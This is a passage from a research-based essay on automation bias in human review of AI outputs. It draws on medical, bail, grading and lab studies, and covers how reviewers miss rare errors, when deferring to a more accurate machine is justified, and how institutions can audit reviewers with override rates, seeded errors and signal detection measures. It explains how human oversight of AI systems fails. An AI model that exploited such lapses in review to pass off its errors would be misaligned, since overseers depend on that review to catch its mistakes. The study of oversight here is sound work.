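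The physicians would have had difficulty recognizing that the labels were misleading. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Even with identical true recovery rates, chance could easily put the observed rates 10 or 15 percentage points apart. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and the disease was invented, so their medical knowledge gave them no reason to doubt the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been reasonable in these circumstances.

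Believing in the useless drug is harder to defend, because the average physician in the second experiment left about 25 patients untreated and saw roughly 18 of them recover anyway. But people often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it, even when no AI is involved. The AI's labels can explain the 20-point difference between the two ratings, but not why physicians believed the drug worked at all.

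### How far expertise protects

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in several of these studies. The effect was clearest in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. The AI falsely reported an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such ratings, consistent with three readers each rating ten scans, so a single susceptible expert could have changed the result.

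*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. The software it tested underlines behaviours in a child's medical notes that may indicate autism, then suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so two-thirds of the time. But only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, and the fully trained clinicians did slightly worse when the software was right (56%), so the exact percentages mean little. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

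Other results are less favourable to experts. Roser and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how often wrong advice misled them. In the mammography experiment, experience helped a great deal, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. In a randomised trial, wrong advice also misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. Experience probably protects experts best when they can judge the matter directly. A specialist can look at an artery and see a normal branching point, but the physicians treating an invented disease had nothing comparable to go on.

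Experts may also reject good advice more often. In the endoscopy study, they were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, though the study included only four experts. Non-experts more often used correct advice to fix their own mistakes. A hospital that assigned only its most senior doctors to review AI outputs might therefore let through fewer of the AI's errors but benefit less from its correct advice.

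### Experts who give AI too little weight

Doctors in the endoscopy study made more errors by ignoring the AI than by following it. They gave a wrong final answer despite correct advice in 165 of the 1,034 cases, and abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 20. They were right in 74% of cases with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 85%. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, some said only that it "did not feel right".

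In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment by economists, professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and benefited less from them than they could have. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI have both studied the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have examined different things, because the same shadow could mislead both the radiologist and the AI.

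Over-reliance is far from universal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 10 that described over-reliance or related biases. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a system make a mistake. Many of the studies were not designed to look for over-reliance, so the count does not mean that it occurs in 18% of settings.

Most of these experiments also measure only whether an expert's answer changed. They are good evidence that wrong advice can make experts less accurate, but weaker evidence that experts stop looking for information. A radiologist, for example, has to look at the mammogram to rate it. The missed cancers in the eye-tracking study come closer to showing that readers failed to search, but their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect, which does not suggest that they had stopped searching in general.

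### Whether the label "AI" matters

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. If that result is typical, much of what researchers call automation bias in medicine is a general difficulty in resisting confident advice.

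Public officials may sometimes be more sceptical of machines. In research by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022), civil servants were less inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction about a teacher than a human expert's. In another of their experiments, members of the Dutch public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This selective adherence, as the researchers call it, can be harder to notice than blanket approval, because a reviewer who rejects some outputs appears to be using judgement. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to such bias.

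A larger experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), found that the label did matter. The researchers recruited 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece and showed about half of them a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list stated that four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. Some of these teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, and all of them could change it.

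According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers were significantly less likely to correct the harsh mark if they thought it came from AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the AI label made the "grading fairness gap" 22% larger. This increase is relative, so if teachers left a colleague's mark one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 points too low.

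The effect is modest, but the teachers had the evidence against the mark on the page in front of them, which rules out the most common explanation for following wrong advice, that people fail to look things up. Students in Skitka's written scenarios also had all the evidence in view, but they showed no overall preference for the computer. The teachers were experienced professionals judging ordinary schoolwork, and the word "AI" still made them more willing to leave a pupil with an unfair mark.

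## Why reviewers stop checking

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people fail to check a machine's output even when they know it can be wrong. One is that their attention drifts when the machine keeps being right. The other is that they judge, often without realising it, that checking is not worth the effort. Both fit the premise that ignorance is not the main cause. A larger reward for accuracy should lead people to check more if they are avoiding the effort, but it may not if their attention has drifted.

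### How attention drifts from a reliable machine

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias.

Their model describes a cycle. Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves doses that software proposes, while also answering the phone and preparing urgent orders. The pharmacist cannot give everything full attention, and because the software has been right for months, its proposals seem the safest thing to neglect. The pharmacist begins to approve them without opening the patient's chart. Nearly all the doses are still correct, and when one is wrong the pharmacist may never hear about it. The shortcut seems to work, so the pharmacist uses it more. Discovering a serious mistake can break the cycle, but this rarely happens with a very reliable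 system.

The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Its conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is too strong, because Skitka's follow-up experiment found that training people about commission errors reduced those errors.

Competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation, since automation bias also occurs without them. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight in their estimates when time was short, but also cite research in which people relied on automation less when they had to hurry.

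### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reliable machine also makes errors harder to catch for reviewers who keep looking, because people often miss things that seldom appear. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the 2005 experiment that established this. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors are just as rare for a reviewer whose decision aid is right 99% of the time.

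The effect also appears in clinical practice. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, keeping the share of mammograms that showed cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were caught by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably cared more about what looked like real patients than about a laboratory exercise, which should have reduced misses in the clinic.

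Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices. It was very large on average, though small studies tended to report the most extreme results, so the true figure may be lower. Demanding more evidence for something rare reduces false alarms and is usually sensible, but not when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

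The same analysis complicates the last step of the attentional model, in which a lack of feedback lets neglect continue. People's reluctance to report targets increased more in experiments that told them after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, if the pharmacist were told after each approval whether the dose was correct, most of the feedback would confirm that the software was right.

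Feedback about misses can instead reduce them. Kunar and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than a group that received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling images with cancer from images without it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for finding the rarer targets also improved their detection of them, although rarity still influenced the search more than reward did.

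### When checking is worth the reviewer's time

The second explanation treats checking as a choice that has a cost. In its simplest form, a reviewer gains by checking an output only if

e × d × L > c

where

- *e* is the chance that the output contains an error,
- *d* is the chance that checking finds the error,
- *L* is the loss the reviewer bears if the error goes through, and
- *c* is the verification cost, the time and effort the check takes.

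Suppose that 2% of a decision aid's outputs are wrong, and that a check takes six minutes and finds 60% of errors. Each error that gets through takes the reviewer 30 minutes to fix. Checking 100 outputs would then take ten hours and catch 1.2 errors on average, saving the reviewer 36 minutes.

The institution has more to lose from an error. Suppose the resulting complaints, compensation and harm to the people it serves are equivalent to 1,000 minutes of work. A check then saves the institution 12 minutes on average, twice the time it takes. The institution therefore wants a check that the reviewer has no personal reason to do, even though both know exactly how often the machine fails.

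| Whose gain, and what changes | e | d | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 2% | 60% | 30 | 6 | 0.36 | No |
| Institution | 2% | 60% | 1,000 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Reviewer who detects more errors | 2% | 90% | 30 | 6 | 0.54 | No |
| Reviewer with a faster check | 2% | 60% | 30 | 0.3 | 0.36 | Yes |

Training that raised detection from 60% to 90% would increase the value of a check to the institution from 12 minutes to 18, but only for outputs that reviewers checked. The reviewer's gain would still be about half a minute. Shortening the check to 18 seconds, for instance by putting the relevant passage of a patient's record beside the output, would make it just worthwhile for the reviewer. The institution could also change its rules on workload and blame so that the reviewer bears more of the loss. With a six-minute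 check, however, the reviewer's loss would have to rise from 30 minutes to more than 500.

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the time lost when reviewers overturn correct outputs, which can be enough that checking no longer benefits the institution. If checking led the reviewer to overturn just 1% of the correct outputs, and the institution also lost 1,000 minutes to each such mistake, it would lose an average of 9.8 minutes per output. That would leave 2.2 of the 12 minutes gained, which is less than the six minutes the check takes, so the institution would do better without the check.

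### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the effort explanation in five experiments with 731 online workers, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong about one time in five. The researchers measured how many of the wrong suggestions participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25% of them.

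In the first experiment, the mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Participants who saw only the AI's suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, which were easy to solve without help. Others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path visibly ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where checking a path was much less work than solving the maze, but made no clear difference on the small or medium ones.

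A second experiment gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". Participants had to trace each step on the maze to check these directions, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no path. In a third experiment, the highlighted path turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Such marking is unlikely to be much use outside the laboratory, because software that could locate its mistakes this exactly could avoid making them.

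In the fourth experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. This fits the formula. Their basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. A check that always found the error would earn them about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate, or half a minute's pay, but less than a second's pay at the lower rate.

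In the same experiment, highlighting the path made the check easier and reduced over-reliance by more than twice as much as raising the reward fiftyfold to 50 cents (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model). However, 50 cents is still a small sum, and a larger reward might have had more effect.

In the fifth experiment, participants could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for written directions. People evidently value an easy check enough to pay for it, though 19 credits were worth only about two cents.

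Together, the experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier and accuracy pays better, but weaker evidence that people accept wrong suggestions because they choose to save effort. Some participants may have tried to solve a large maze, failed, and accepted the AI's suggestion because they had no better answer. The highlighted path made errors more visible as well as quicker to find, so it probably raised *d* while lowering *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the stakes were low and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, so the results may not carry over to professional work.

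### A larger test with mixed results

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The table containing the correct figure was on the same screen. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while others also had to correct any they marked wrong.

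The extra step made people reject fewer figures and let more errors through, as the effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so they were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Having to enter a value adds to the effort of rejecting an output, which is separate from the effort of checking it. The formula omits this effort, but it matters wherever a reviewer can approve with one click and must write a justification to refuse. Such a reviewer might check a case, suspect an error and still approve it.

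A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no consistent difference. This need not contradict the maze experiments, because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence for the whole task. Beck and colleagues suggest another reason, that participants were already doing their best. The errors participants missed support this, because they caught 82% of the figures with misspelt or mistyped values but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, although every screen included a summary of those rules.

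That result counts against the claim that reviewers fail mainly for lack of effort, attention or incentives. Many of these participants looked at the evidence and did not understand it. Making the evidence easier to reach would not have helped them, but teaching them the reporting rules might have. They lacked knowledge of the subject, which general AI literacy training would not provide.

Attitude towards AI and automation was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Fewer than half of the participants had answered a questionnaire about it a week earlier, and among them the sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts. Sceptics may expect errors to be more common. But the researchers did not manipulate attitudes, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them good at checking.

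### What the formula leaves out

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people's weighing of the costs and benefits of checking as subconscious, and habit can replace it altogether. After hundreds of uneventful approvals, a reviewer may click through a case in which a check would have been quick and the possible loss enormous. Jon McNeill, the Tesla president who drove past his exits while reading email, could have died if Autopilot had failed. A cost-benefit account can explain his behaviour only by assuming that he thought failure almost impossible, and an account that can assume any belief it needs can explain any behaviour. A lapse of attention is a better explanation, because people do not decide to let their minds wander after judging the expected gain from concentrating too small. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*,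 studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets and attributed most of the missed rare ones to such lapses.

Fluent text can also make a reader feel that no check is needed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts verifying data analyses written by an AI. They began by asking what the AI had done, and turned to whether the results made sense once something looked wrong. Errors in a well-written text may not look wrong. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that because language models generate plausibility, a reader cannot judge a text's reliability from its surface and has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Added explanations can make this worse. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), reports an experiment in which explanations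 made answers seem better, reduced follow-up questions and led people to accept more wrong answers.

Even people who do check may check badly. In the experiment *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while getting information from a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which takes almost no effort but is unlikely to find the error. When the chatbot was wrong, participants also agreed with it more often if it had a warm manner, although the only term in the formula that warmth affects is a person's impression of how likely an error is.

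Ignorance may contribute to such impressions. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know, and training could correct that. But a more accurate estimate would not be enough in the worked example, where a check takes six minutes and the loss is 30 minutes. The reviewer would have to believe that more than a third of the outputs were wrong for checking to be worthwhile.

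Many professionals check anyway because they care about doing the job well. Kunar and colleagues asked volunteers with no medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, and those who first read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers searching for letters but not those searching for cancers, perhaps because looking for cancer was already motivating. Conscience and pride can count as part of *L*, since a radiologist who misses a tumour may suffer over it even if nobody else finds out. To justify the six-minute check in the example, they would have to make an error feel as bad as losing another 470 minutes of work, or nearly eight hours. A missed tumour could easily feel worse than that, but wrongly refusing a $350 blood test probably would not.

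## Telling a rubber stamp from justified agreement

Conscientious checking can also make decisions worse. If a machine is right more often than its reviewer, the reviewer will be wrong in most of their disagreements, and overriding the machine will usually replace a correct output with a mistake. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in JAMA in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who stays in the loop to correct its errors will probably make care worse. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in medical AI, one as the head of Curai Health and the other as an investor in it and in OpenAI, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic behind their argument.

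### A machine that is right 95% of the time

Suppose an office has to answer a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. The machine is right in 95% of them, and a reviewer working alone would be right in 80%. Their errors are independent, so the reviewer is just as accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong as on the rest.

| | Reviewer would be right | Reviewer would be wrong |
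|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The reviewer and the machine disagree in 230 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time, and the machine is right in 190 of these cases. A reviewer who always followed their own view would correct 40 of the machine's errors but add 190 new ones, leaving 200 errors in total, compared with 50 if they had approved every output.

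A more selective reviewer can improve on the machine. If the reviewer overrides it 35 times and is right in 25 of them, those 25 corrections and 10 new mistakes leave 35 errors. In general, if the machine makes *M* errors and the reviewer overrides it *n* times, *r* of them rightly, the number of errors left is

M − r + (n − r) = M + n − 2r

This is smaller than *M* only if *r* is more than half of *n*, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right.

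| What the reviewer does | Overrides | Right overrides | Errors left | Agreement with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Always follows their own view | 230 | 40 | 200 | 77% |
| Overrides selectively and well | 35 | 25 | 35 | 96.5% |
| Overrides selectively and badly | 35 | 10 | 65 | 96.5% |

An agreement rate of 96.5% can therefore come from either good or bad review. The good reviewer also has to accept the machine's output in 195 of the 230 cases where they disagree with it. To do that, they need to know which of their doubts are based on solid evidence, such as a payslip missing from the machine's data, and which are only a different impression of the same facts.

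The "more than half" rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing a blood clot is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a doctor should override a machine's all-clear whenever the chance of a clot is above one in eleven. The rule also needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers, because a pharmacist may replace one wrong dose with another. In that case, the rule should compare the errors that overrides correct with the errors they introduce.

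### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on whether real overrides meet this standard. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges could also see information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

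Checking those overrides is difficult because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody can observe whether the detention was necessary. Defendants came before stricter or more lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers used the records of lenient judges to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. They then compared each judge with a hypothetical policy that released the same share of defendants but chose them by risk score alone. If the shares differed, a judge who simply believed in releasing more people would look like a poor judge of risk.

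On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

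For the typical judge, these results support Emanuel's argument, but they also show that a person can contribute even when the machine is more accurate. Requiring every judge to follow the score would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

### People and machines together

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight in its experiment. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist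 alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two kinds of information properly. They measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

Across many tasks, how well people and AI perform together depends heavily on which is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better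 (−0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging when the AI is wrong.

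Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, and an office may not know in advance which is better. The experiments also reflect what researchers chose to study, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. In the three experiments where people and AI did separate parts of the task, the average result was positive, but far too uncertain to prove a gain.

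The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new research appears. Its October 2026 results, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. People and AI together again did better when they handled different parts of the work, but this could be due to other features of those experiments.

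Machines now far outperform people on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* (*Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI, 2026). The system imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

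Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal, so generalists are a weak comparison. The physicians also worked without the system, and checking a proposed diagnosis can be much easier than making one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may know exactly which test would rule it out. The 36% therefore probably understates what the same physicians could contribute as reviewers. It is still a reason for them not to reject the system's diagnosis merely because they would have chosen another.

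### When to defer

How much a reviewer can add depends on which cases the reviewer gets wrong, as well as how many. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer could in principle catch 40 of the machine's 50 errors because the two erred independently. If the reviewer's 200 errors instead included all 50 of the machine's, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading form, the reviewer would still be right 80% of the time, but every disagreement would be the reviewer's mistake. If the reviewer were right in all 50 cases the machine got wrong, the reviewer could in principle catch every machine error. Errors are complementary to the extent that one party tends to be right where the other is wrong.

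In 2026, the medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu proposed a framework for choosing among deference, scrutiny and collaboration, based on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI and how much their errors overlap. Deference makes sense when the AI is clearly more accurate and the clinician would miss most of the cases it misses. Scrutiny makes sense when the clinician is more accurate. Collaboration helps most when each can catch the other's errors.

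The bail study shows why an institution would have trouble applying this to a whole profession at once, since deference would suit most of the judges but collaboration would suit a few. The right choice can also vary from case to case. A hospital might defer to an AI on common fractures but scrutinise it on children's X-rays if the AI's training data included few of them. The hospital needs to know how its own staff and the AI perform on the same cases, and few published accuracy figures provide that comparison.

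Whether a human-AI pair counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes a related article in which Rodman and Zwaan ask whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than a human alone. The people judging hotel reviews would pass that test because they improved from 55% to 69%, but the AI would have scored 73% without them. The test is right when the law or the nature of the work requires a person to decide. An institution that is free to let the machine decide also has to compare the pair with the machine alone.

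Deference of this kind is still approval without examination, but it differs from rubber-stamping because the institution has chosen it on evidence and says so. If a hospital concludes that its doctors cannot improve on an AI's readings, it can use the readings without a doctor's sign-off and check a sample of them. Asking a doctor to sign each one would add cost and wrongly suggest to patients that the doctor had examined it.

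### What an accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure describes the machine's performance on its test cases. The cases it handles later may differ, for instance after a hospital buys a new scanner or an agency changes its eligibility rules. If the machine's accuracy in the 1,000-case example fell from 95% to 75%, approving everything would leave 250 errors, while relying on the reviewer's own judgement would leave 200. Deferring to the machine would then be the worse policy, but reviewers who had stopped examining cases would struggle to notice.

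The machine's average accuracy can also hide a group for whom it works badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed and 30 of the machine's 50 errors concern them. The machine is then right for 98% of the other applicants but only 70% of the self-employed. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time in every group should use their own judgement for the self-employed and follow the machine for everyone else. This would reduce the total from 50 errors to 40.

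A reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that a system is losing accuracy or treating a group unfairly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight of single outputs as they appear from oversight of a system's behaviour over many cases. In their example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy and eventually retrains the model. Unfair treatment of a group likewise becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions. These problems are therefore a stronger reason to examine outcomes in bulk than to have someone approve every case.

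A person whom a court detains or a welfare office turns away has an interest in knowing why, and can contest the reasons only if somebody states them. Telling that person that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't explain the decision, because the same is true for the 50 people about whom the system is wrong. Somebody who has read the file can give reasons based on it and can notice when there are none. This is a reason to examine each case even if the examiner ends up agreeing with the machine, but not a reason to override the machine on weak grounds. The reasons people give are also not always the ones that moved them, as shown by the pilots who remembered warning signs that were absent.

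### Override rates and review times

Institutions that want to know whether agreement is justified usually start with the data their software already collects. The override rate is the easiest to obtain, but it is a weak indicator of quality, as the worked example and the judges both show. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. A recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent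 with the recommendation changing the consequences of those decisions for the judge.

A change in the override rate can be hard to interpret even with excellent data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after the hospitals introduced an AI that flags suspected clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in its first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them, and the researchers say that their data fit either explanation. The software's interface also improved during the study, which may also have affected the rate.

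Other records from the same hospitals do not settle the matter. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but a modest number of missed clots might not noticeably change the death rate among everyone scanned. The software also logged when a radiologist hovered the cursor over an alert. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's flags, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI and the 45% group actively vetted it. If so, the two groups had the same agreement rate despite working in nearly opposite ways.

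Review time is more useful, mainly because a very short time can show that no examination took place. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a denial shows this if the decision required the patient's records. A long time shows only that the file was open, and more time does not guarantee a better decision. In an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), participants solved word puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Those who received only a recommendation averaged 29 seconds per puzzle, while those who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation averaged 49. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

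Time stamps can also mislead when they cover more than the reading itself. In the lung-clot study, the average time per scan was steady at 3.6 hours, but this was measured from when a doctor ordered the scan. Most of that time was probably waiting, so the figure cannot show whether radiologists were reading the scans more or less carefully.

### Seeded errors

An institution can test directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among the real outputs. If a welfare office inserts 20 wrong assessments into a caseworker's queue over several months and the caseworker approves all 20, their agreement with the rest means very little. The office has to intercept the seeded decisions before they affect anyone. It also needs to know how often the caseworker rejects correct assessments, since someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

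A software fault once created something close to a test of whether staff were rubber-stamping. In a study co-written by Chouldechova (2022), staff at a child-welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to a child, and the fault made it show wrong scores for some calls. After the hotline introduced the tool, decisions moved closer to its assessments overall, but staff were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. Their agreement was therefore at least partly selective. The errors were unplanned, so staff could not have been on guard for a test.

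Planned tests are harder to get right. The seeded errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still miss a misapplied rule. They also have to be rare, or reviewers will look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. But when errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough results. A reviewer who handles 100 outputs a day and meets one seeded error in every 500 will need 100 working days to see 20 of them. If the reviewer catches 12, the true detection rate could still be between about 36% and 81%, so seeded errors are better suited to judging a department than a single employee.

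### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers can catch the same number of errors for different reasons. One may be good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, while the other may just reject many outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the first reviewer's skill, called *sensitivity*, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence a reviewer demands before rejecting an output.

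Both come from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Benk and Miller give the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

*Z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A sensitivity (*d′*) of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. A higher criterion (*c*) means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting an output.

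| Reviewer in the 1,000-case example | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
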